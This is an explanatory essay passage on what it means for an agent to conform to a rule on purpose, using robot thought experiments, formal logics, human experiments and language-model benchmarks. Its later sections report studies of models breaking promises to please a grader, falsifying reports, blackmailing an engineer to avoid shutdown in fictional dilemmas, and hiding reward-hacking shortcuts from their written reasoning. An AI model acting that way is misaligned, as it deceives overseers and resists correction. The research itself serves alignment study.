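This logic also blocks the step from "E intends to stay out" to "E intends to stay out if the rule requires it". An "if" statement solves an agent's problem only if both of its parts do. "The rule requires it" solves nothing for E, so E does not intend the conditional. Unfortunately, P doesn't intend it either, because P has no more control than E over what the hospital requires. (The language also has no operator for obligation, so "the rule requires it" would have to be an ordinary statement with no internal structure.)

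The statement *c* works better. In Khaitovich and Özgün's logic, an agent can intend one of two simple statements and not the other, even if both are true in exactly the same situations. If P's problem is whether to keep the rule and E's is whether to enter the corridor, P intends *c* and E intends only to be outside, even after both have read the notice. This is the same distinction as the clerk's, and it captures the difference between aiming at an act *de dicto* and *de re*.

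But the modeller has to supply the decision problems. The model does not determine whether "shall I keep the rule?" is P's problem or E's, so an engineer trying to find out which kind of robot the hospital had bought would need the answer before drawing the model. The classes of plans in the logic of knowingly complying have a similar fault. Khaitovich and Özgün also leave beliefs, changes over time and a formal account of control to future work, so their logic cannot yet represent a robot that learns of an amendment and changes its route.

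### Guaranteeing the outcome

Ramírez Abarca distinguishes intentional action from what Davidson called the intention *with which* someone acts, the reason behind a choice. The logics above model intentional action, but purposive conformity seems to be a case of the second, since P takes the long way *in order to* keep the rule.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) aim to formalise the intention with which an artificial agent acts. They use causal models, diagrams in which arrows connect an agent's decision to its effects and then to what the agent values. They build on Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some alternative action would have been at least as good for it had that outcome been guaranteed whatever it did.

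In Ward and colleagues' example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If the insurance company were going to pay him anyway, Bob would have no reason to start a fire, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy it.

In the corridor case, the outcome to guarantee is that the robot satisfies the rule. Suppose the hospital gives one robot a permit that lets it satisfy the rule by either route, while the ban still applies to all the others. P treats breaking the rule as equivalent to a 3-minute delay.

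| Robot | Route with the permit | Why | Aims to satisfy the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | corridor | 4 minutes is less than 6 | yes |
| S | corridor | no breach, so no penalty | yes |
| K | way round | still wants the log | no |
| E | way round | still wants to stay out | no |
| T | way round | the trolleys are still there | no |

This is the right answer in every row. The permit changes only whether the robot satisfies the rule and what follows from that. Lifting the rule would also lead the porters to move their trolleys, so T would switch to the corridor along with P and S.

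Causal models can also separate staying out from satisfying the rule when E is certain of the rule and the two therefore always go together. Sets of situations could not do this. In a causal diagram the two are different nodes, so the modeller can intervene to fix one and leave the other unchanged.

To use the method, someone must still add "satisfies the current rule" to the diagram as a separate point. For a robot with an explicit planner, an engineer can check whether the planner contains anything that corresponds to it. For a learned controller this may be unclear, so Ward and colleagues give two definitions. The subjective one uses the agent's own model of the world, and the behavioural one depends on whether the agent would change its decision if the outcome were guaranteed. They prove that the two agree if the agent is "robustly optimal", which roughly means that it would still make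 the best decision after any such change to its situation. A robot that never met a permit in training might ignore one and go round as usual, and the behavioural definition would then miss an aim that the robot had.

Ties cause a smaller problem. A robot that has to guess between two unlabelled lifts initially regards both as equally good. Under a literal reading of the test, the robot did not take its lift in order to satisfy the rule, because the other lift was already an equally good alternative before anything had been guaranteed. The modeller can avoid this result by comparing the robot's choice with a different alternative, such as a closer clean lift that the robot recognises, but then the result depends on which alternatives the modeller includes.

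### When either reason would be enough

Suppose the hospital has another delivery robot, D, that takes the long way if the rule is in force *or* if it has an errand along that route.

| | Errand | No errand |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in force | way round | way round |
| Rule lifted | way round | corridor |

If the rule is lifted on a morning when D has no errand, D goes through the corridor, so its route depended on the rule. When D does have an errand, it takes the same route with or without the rule, and so looks like K.

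The permit test has the same difficulty. Suppose D counts a breach as 3 minutes and losing the log as 5. With an errand, the corridor counts as 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 minutes, against 6 for the long way. A permit reduces the 12 to 9, and having someone else collect the log instead reduces it to 7. Neither guarantee makes the corridor worth taking, so the simple test implies that D goes round neither to satisfy the rule nor to collect the log. That cannot be right, because D has two good reasons to go round.

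Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's full definition avoids this by guaranteeing several outcomes at once. An agent intends every outcome in the smallest group that, if guaranteed together, would make some alternative as good as the agent's choice. If D has both the permit and the log, the corridor takes 4 minutes, so D intends both. The next table applies the same calculation to other robots with errands. All of them go round at first, and a figure of 6 or less means the corridor has become at least as good.

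| Cost of a breach | Cost of losing the log | Corridor with permit | Corridor with log guaranteed | Corridor with both | The robot aims to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 4 | satisfy the rule and collect the log |
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 4 | collect the log |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 4 | satisfy the rule |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 | satisfy the rule and collect the log |

The second robot gives the rule some weight, but too little to affect its route, and the definition correctly excludes that weight. In the last row, neither reason would have been enough alone.

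A simpler fix is to cancel D's errand before issuing the permit. This gives the right result for D, and it correctly shows that K has no aim to conform, because K takes the corridor as soon as the errand is cancelled. But it tests what a robot *would* do for the sake of the rule rather than what it is doing now.

The difference matters because two programs can respond identically to every combination of rule and errand and still work differently inside. In many programming languages, a test of the form "errand or rule" stops as soon as the first part is true. A robot with this test never reads the rule on a morning with an errand. If the order is reversed, the robot reads the rule first and never checks its errands while the rule is in force. On a morning with both, the first robot goes round because of the errand and the second because of the rule. Since they take the same route in every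 case, no experiment that only switches the rule and the errand on and off can distinguish them. An engineer would have to trace the steps each program carried out.

An older distinction between kinds of machine also depends on how they work inside. In 2006 the philosopher James Moor separated *implicit* ethical agents, which are designed to avoid unethical results, from *explicit* ones, which represent ethical considerations and reason with them. In 2018 Sjur Dyrkolbotn, Truls Pedersen and Marija Slavkovik suggested ways to make this distinction formal. A robot whose designer deleted the corridor from its map to keep it out would be implicit, and P would be explicit. But S and D would be explicit too, because they also represent the rule and reason with it, whatever moves D on a given morning. Moor's distinction is about how an agent is able to reason, while purposive conformity also depends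 on which of the agent's reasons led to a particular act.

### What a definition needs

The failures of these attempts show what a formal definition of purposive conformity would have to do:

1. It must represent satisfying the rule separately from the act that the rule requires, and keep the two apart when the agent knows what the rule is. Otherwise E conforms on purpose.
2. It must not turn foreseen results into aims, or K conforms on purpose.
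3. The aim must be a reason for the agent's choice. An intention that merely accompanies the choice, as in the BOID version of K, is not enough.
4. It must include S, which satisfies the rule as a means, and exclude T, which only uses the rule to predict where trolleys will be.
5. It must not require the agent to know that it is conforming, because of the robot that guesses the right lift.
6. It must allow for more than one sufficient reason.
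7. The choice must control the behaviour. On the morning when P's steering unit crashes, P chooses the long way for the right reason and takes it by accident.

The causal definition comes closest. It meets the first four requirements if the diagram is right, and the sixth if it uses groups of outcomes. It has trouble with the fifth when there are ties. To meet the seventh, it needs a further condition on how the choice leads to the movement, and philosophers still disagree about such conditions.

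Surprisingly, nobody seems to have combined these pieces, although most have existed for years. Monitors in open systems ignore an agent's aims because outsiders cannot see them. That does not explain why logicians have modelled knowing conformity but not purposive conformity, since an agent's knowledge is just as hidden as its aims.

The need to limit computation is a better explanation for the logics. Areces and colleagues chose a narrow language for this reason, and they point out that formalising any one concept uses only a small part of a stit logic's power. Adding intentions to their language would give up some of this advantage. Ramírez Abarca took the richer approach but could not establish whether the resulting logic's axioms prove everything that is true in all its models. A complete set of axioms is known only for a variant that ranks outcomes on two separate scales, one for objective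 and one for subjective obligations. It is also not known whether the original logic is decidable.

The remaining explanation is that these logics come from the study of blame. Broersen began with the guilty mind in criminal law, and Ramírez Abarca's leading example is the trial of a driver who ran over a traffic officer. To convict the driver of murder, the prosecution has to show that she intended to kill him, but not that she intended to break the law, so a logic of blame does not need intentions about the law itself. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen then defined praise by reversing the pattern, so that an agent earns the most praise if it knowingly and intentionally does what it ought to do. Because this definition also leaves out intentions about the rule itself, E earns the highest praise for keeping a rule it would ignore.

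## Evidence that can tell the kinds of conformity apart

In the EMIL-A simulations, the researchers knew why each agent conformed because they had written its program. Nobody can look up a person's or a language model's motives this way, so an experimenter has to infer them from behaviour. Behaviour in one situation is not enough, since four hospital robots with different motives all took the long way at ten o'clock. The experimenter has to change one thing, hold everything else fixed, and see which agents behave differently.

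Three changes are especially useful:

| What the experimenter changes | Which robots respond | What this separates |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent knows about the rule | P and S, but not K | aiming to conform from conforming anyway |
| What the agent believes about the penalty | S, but not P | conforming as a means from conforming for its own sake |
| What the rule requires | P and S, but not E | aiming to keep the rule from aiming at the act it happens to require |

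Holding everything else fixed can be difficult. Robot T avoids the corridor during the ban only because porters park trolleys there, so if the porters move their trolleys when the rule changes, T will respond just as P does. The agent also has to learn about the change, because S doesn't respond to a broken door sensor until it finds out that the sensor is broken. An agent with two sufficient reasons to conform may not respond when the experimenter removes only one of them.

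### People at a red light

Gächter and colleagues ran experiments of this kind with 14,034 people, most of whom they recruited online. Each participant moved a circle across a screen, past a red traffic light, to a finishing line. Participants started with 20 units of money and lost one every second. The instructions included a rule to wait until the light turned green, but participants could go through at any time. Those who waited gave up about half of what they could have earned. All participants acted alone and anonymously, breaking the rule hurt nobody, and there was no penalty for breaking it.

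In these conditions, 55 to 70 per cent of participants followed the rule. Gächter and his co-authors consider four possible sources of conformity: respect for the rule itself, incentives, social expectations (beliefs about what others do and approve of), and social preferences (concern for the people a violation would affect). In the basic task, the incentives favour breaking the rule and doing so affects nobody else, which leaves respect for the rule and social expectations as possible sources.

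They then reintroduced the other two sources with new participants. In one version, jumping the light cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross. Two more versions kept the donation and added a chance that a violator would lose all their earnings.

| Version | Followed the rule |
|---|---|
| No donation, no penalty | 55% |
| Donation at stake | 61% |
| Donation, and a 10% chance of the penalty | 62% |
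| Donation, and a 90% chance of the penalty | 78% |

The weak penalty made almost no difference, as one would expect if participants were weighing the money, because a violator could still expect to keep nine-tenths of their earnings. The strong penalty raised conformity by 16 percentage points. So roughly one participant in six, like robot S, conformed only when a penalty was likely, while more than half conformed without any penalty.

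To separate respect for rules from social expectations, Gächter and colleagues asked other participants to decide in advance whether to follow the rule in each of five scenarios, ranging from one where hardly anyone else followed it to one where almost everyone did. Twenty per cent followed the rule in all five scenarios, 34 per cent followed it in none, and 31 per cent followed it only once enough others did. The remaining 15 per cent showed no consistent pattern. In scenarios that instead varied how many people *disapproved* of violations, 19 per cent always followed the rule. The researchers treat these unconditional followers as a proxy for people with an intrinsic respect for rules. Random answers cannot explain a group of this size, since someone who tossed a coin for each scenario would follow the rule in all five only 3 per cent of the time.

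This proxy for purposive conformity leaves out people who wait because they think others expect it, though they also aim to keep the rule as a means of meeting that expectation. Merely copying others would not count as purposive conformity, and a further experiment gives some evidence that participants were not doing this. Seeing other participants wait barely increased conformity, while seeing six others go through the red light reduced it from 77 to 55 per cent. Simple copying should work in both directions, although at 77 per cent there was less room for an increase.

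In another respect the proxy is too broad, because it counts all conformity that remains after the experimenters have removed the other motives they thought of. A habit of stopping at red lights is not the main explanation, since 60 per cent of participants also conformed in an abstract version where the rule was to wait in a grey area until a cross disappeared. Inattention may explain some of the conformity. When participants first had to answer questions about how they could earn money, conformity at the traffic light fell from 70 to 58 per cent, though the questions may also have made the money more tempting. People prone to shame were more likely to follow the rule, and someone who waits to avoid feeling ashamed conforms as a means to that end.

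Patient people were also more likely to follow the rule, perhaps because they do not mind waiting whether or not there is a rule, as robot E does not mind going round. A rule that does not require waiting would test this. In an experiment by other researchers, whose results Gächter and his colleagues report, participants were told to put balls into a blue bucket although a yellow one paid more. On average across five countries, 56 per cent complied, which patience would not explain. Together, the experiments are strong evidence that many people conform on purpose without a sanction, but weaker evidence that they do so for the rule's own sake.

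### Failing to notice a norm and failing to give it weight

An agent that breaks a norm may not have noticed that the norm applied, or it may have noticed and broken it anyway. *NormAct* separates these cases by changing only what the agent is told. Three planners based on language models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) planned the same 550 tasks with three different prompts. The first did not mention a norm, the second named a broad category such as traffic rules, and the third stated the specific rule. Compliance rose from 24.7 per cent with the first prompt to 43.9 per cent with the second and 63.8 per cent with the third.

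Without a cue, the planners never washed a used dish or returned a shared object. When the prompt stated the rule, they washed the dish in 43 per cent of trials and returned the object in 50 per cent. They were therefore often able to comply but had not applied the norm without a cue.

The benchmark's error labels show the same change. Failures to identify the norm fell from 47.3 to 12.5 per cent of trials, while "goal–norm tradeoff" errors, in which a planner pursued either the goal or the norm at the other's expense, rose from 6.8 to 21.9 per cent. The cue probably revealed conflicts that the planners had missed before, because a planner that has not noticed a norm cannot weigh it against anything. The rise therefore does not mean that planners gave less weight to norms once they knew about them. Some of these errors may also come from giving the norm too much weight. With the specific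 rule, planners kept the norm but failed to reach the goal in 13 per cent of trials.

A clearer measure of too little weight is how often a planner reaches its goal by breaking the norm. For Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers also tested with other kinds of cue, the published rates imply the figures in the last column:

| What the prompt added | Norm kept | Goal reached by breaking the norm |
|---|---|---|
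| Nothing | 21.6% | 58.1% |
| Five general norms from a database | 24.5% | 60.5% |
| Broad category | 43.5% | 35.4% |
| Description of the relevant details of the scene | 67.1% | 17.3% |
| Specific rule | 70.4% | 15.3% |

If every violation in the last row came from giving the rule too little weight, that would still account for only 15 per cent of tasks, compared with 58 per cent without a cue. Most of the original violations therefore seem to have been failures of recognition. The planner also needed facts about the scene more than it needed general norms. It resembled robot C, which had the corridor rule in its memory but did not realise that the rule was in force. (The comparison is not entirely fair to the database, because nobody checked whether the norms it supplied were relevant.)

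A planner that complies only after learning the specific rule is not conforming unwittingly or because of an unrelated errand like K's. But it may be following the prompt instead of the norm, since a rule in a prompt looks much like an instruction from the user. The description of the scene, which gave no rule or instruction, worked almost as well. This is evidence against that explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a description that picks out exactly the relevant details could hint at what the user wants.

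These are also familiar norms of courtesy and safety. A planner that waits its turn might be reproducing polite behaviour from its training data, or it might be taking the people in the queue into account without aiming to follow a norm.

### Norms that a newcomer could not already know

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made such explanations less likely by using invented, arbitrary norms. A newcomer enters a simulated community, such as the customers of a café, to run errands. The community's hidden norm might forbid using one of the exits, require people to alternate between moving and waiting, or require the queue to zigzag. The newcomer can physically break the norm, but each violation immediately marks the violator with a red cross that everyone can see.

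The newcomer has 200 steps to watch the others, act, and write down what it thinks the norm is. Its belief is then fixed, and it performs new errands in the same building and in an unfamiliar one. Li and his co-authors designed these errands so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. A route planner that knew nothing about norms completed every errand but broke the norm every time, so agents are unlikely to comply by accident.

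Some of the 50 norms prescribe a particular door, and others forbid one. An agent with a fixed preference for certain doors, like robot E's about the corridor, could not do well across all of them. The norms also have no purpose, so an agent's reason for keeping them could not be that it saw their purpose.

| Newcomer | Errands completed without a violation, same building |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
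| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had about five-sixths fewer failures when it was told the norm, so its main difficulty was learning the norm, not acting on it. It learned mostly from its own violations and hardly at all from seeing others comply. In one case it believed that agents must not approach members of another group, and it kept this belief while other agents made 173 such approaches without being sanctioned. It changed its mind only after it was sanctioned itself.

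Imitation does not seem to explain the successes. Li and colleagues retested GPT-5.6 Sol on the eight norms on which it had a perfect score, this time giving all the other agents an extra habit unrelated to the norm. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm.

Li and his co-authors also trained a conventional learning program on rewards and penalties, separately for each norm. On norms about where agents may go, one version succeeded in 44 per cent of tests in the building where it had trained but in only 8 per cent in a new one. Opus 5 succeeded in 69 per cent in both. The program may have learned that certain squares were costly, like the robot that stored "14 minutes" for the corridor, while Opus 5 could take a description of the norm with it. (Such programs often cope badly with new surroundings anyway, so this is not conclusive.)

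The benchmark does not separate P from S. The designers define the newcomer's reward so that it falls with every sanction, so an agent that wanted only to avoid red crosses would do equally well. To separate the two, the designers could exempt only the newcomer from sanctions, tell it so, and continue to sanction everyone else. S would then take the shortest route, while P would still keep the norm. Switching off all sanctions would be a worse test, because the designers define a norm partly by the sanctions behind it, and an agent could reasonably conclude that the norm had ended.

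### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Language models have a further incentive that an experimenter can't simply remove. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores their outputs, and training strengthens whatever scores well. A model could learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that these two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

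They therefore changed the model's beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. The documents described what each authority wanted but not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. They didn't use the simpler method of stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a model may disbelieve such a statement or recognise it as a test.

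The documents have to describe both authorities. In early trials that described only one, models trained to please a known authority tended to infer that this authority would agree with the one described. A model trained to please users might then follow the grader's preference because it inferred that users shared it. This explanation is much less likely when the documents give the two authorities opposite preferences.

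Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late version from one training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. In one test, each version had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
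|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The two columns together show that whether the late version kept its promises depended mostly on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Someone who saw only the last column would miss this and conclude that further training had made the model more trustworthy. An agent that aimed to keep its promise for its own sake would have kept it in both conditions. The late version is closer to robot S, with the grader's score in place of the ten-minute penalty.

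A second test, in which the model could complete its task only by falsifying a report, gave a similar result. The late version also followed the grader more than the early one did in tests with neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Training made much less difference when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership. It therefore seems to have made the model more inclined to follow the grader in particular, rather than more obedient in general.

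The method does not determine why a model wants the grader's approval. Højmark and his co-authors distinguish *terminal* reward-seeking, where the model wants approval for its own sake, from *instrumental* reward-seeking, where it wants approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Both kinds respond to the documents the same way. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to vary a second belief of the model's, such as whether the grader's verdict can still lead to changes in the model.

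The result also applies only to the situations tested, and the increase across training was weaker and less consistent in two of the four main coding tests. The versions of o3 tested had no safety training, so the result does not show how the released model would behave.

### Training on cases and training with reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic that varied the training of older Claude models. These models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining a similar temptation. The rate of misbehaviour in the test dilemmas fell only from 22 to 15 per cent.

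Kutasov and his co-authors then generated new responses to the same kind of dilemma, in which the assistant also declined but was more likely to discuss its ethics and values. Training on these responses reduced misbehaviour to about 3 per cent. The assistant made the acceptable choice in both sets of examples, so the choice alone cannot explain the difference. By "reasons", they mean explanations that the user can read, not the model's hidden reasoning.

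In a third set of examples, the assistant advised users who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, but faced no dilemma itself. Training on this advice worked as well as the best training on dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written statement of its values, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

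The training with reasons transferred better to unfamiliar situations than the training on cases alone, as it would if the reasons had given the model an aim that the cases did not. But this doesn't establish that the model had such an aim, because a broad version of robot E, a model that had come to dislike harming people, would also refuse to blackmail an engineer, with or without a norm against it.

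The reasons in the examples are mixed. In one, the assistant decides not to alter performance records because it must work within established rules, which is P's reason. It also notes that unauthorised changes are grounds for termination, which is closer to S's. Training on such text could strengthen either motive. One could test whether the model aims to keep the rules as such by training it with reasons to follow an arbitrary rule, announcing an amendment, and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match.

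Kutasov and colleagues also changed the AI's name, which should not matter. In one dilemma about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story was not called Claude. The rules and temptations were the same, so some of its good conduct depended on which character it took itself to be playing.

### Stated reasons as evidence

Asking an agent for its reasons takes less work than running any of these experiments. A language model often gives them without being asked, in the reasoning it writes before answering, and this is sometimes informative. In one transcript from the promise test, the late version of o3 recalled that leadership prohibited broken commitments, noted that the grader ran tests, and described its own plan as deception before carrying it out. This agrees with the effect that changing the model's beliefs had on its behavior.

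But training can change a model's stated reasons without improving its behaviour. The clearest evidence comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google examined a small training run, separate from its production models, in which training pressure reached the model's written reasoning. The model was reward hacking, which means it scored well through shortcuts its designers did not intend. Signs of these shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26 per cent, while related terms became 61 per cent less frequent in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

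In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. The pressure on the reasoning therefore seems to be why the model stopped mentioning them in the other run.

The pressure can change what the model writes about shortcuts without targeting it. The experiments in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* used a common penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour. The model still learned to take shortcuts, but it wrote as though it were really solving the problem.

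This is a problem for any institution that responds to agents according to the reasons they give. The classifier that Slavkovik and colleagues propose can waive a sanction if an agent offers an acceptable justification. Their checks against the facts would catch some false claims, but agents that learn from the outcomes will learn which justifications succeed. Training with reasons creates a related problem. A model trained on thousands of examples of an assistant citing its values is likely to cite those values too, whatever its aims are, so its explanations become weaker evidence of those aims even if its behaviour improves.

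A model's failure to mention a grader is also not good evidence that it is ignoring the grader. In tests designed to detect reward-seeking, the two versions of o3 wrote about graders in about 31 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in about 40 per cent.

A stated reason is still useful because an experimenter can test it. If a robot truthfully says it went round because of the rule, it should use the corridor once it learns the rule has ended, unless it has another reason to go round. Researchers at Anthropic use a model's written reasoning in roughly this way when they judge whether it missed a harm or recognised the harm and acted anyway. They treat the reasoning cautiously and compare it with what the model appeared to believe, what alternatives it had, and how its behaviour changed in similar runs.

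Researchers can also look inside a model. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. These signs show that the model represented the grader, but not that the representation affected its behaviour. K, similarly, has a record of the corridor rule that does not affect its route. For a later model, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which is evidence that the representation had been influencing its behaviour.
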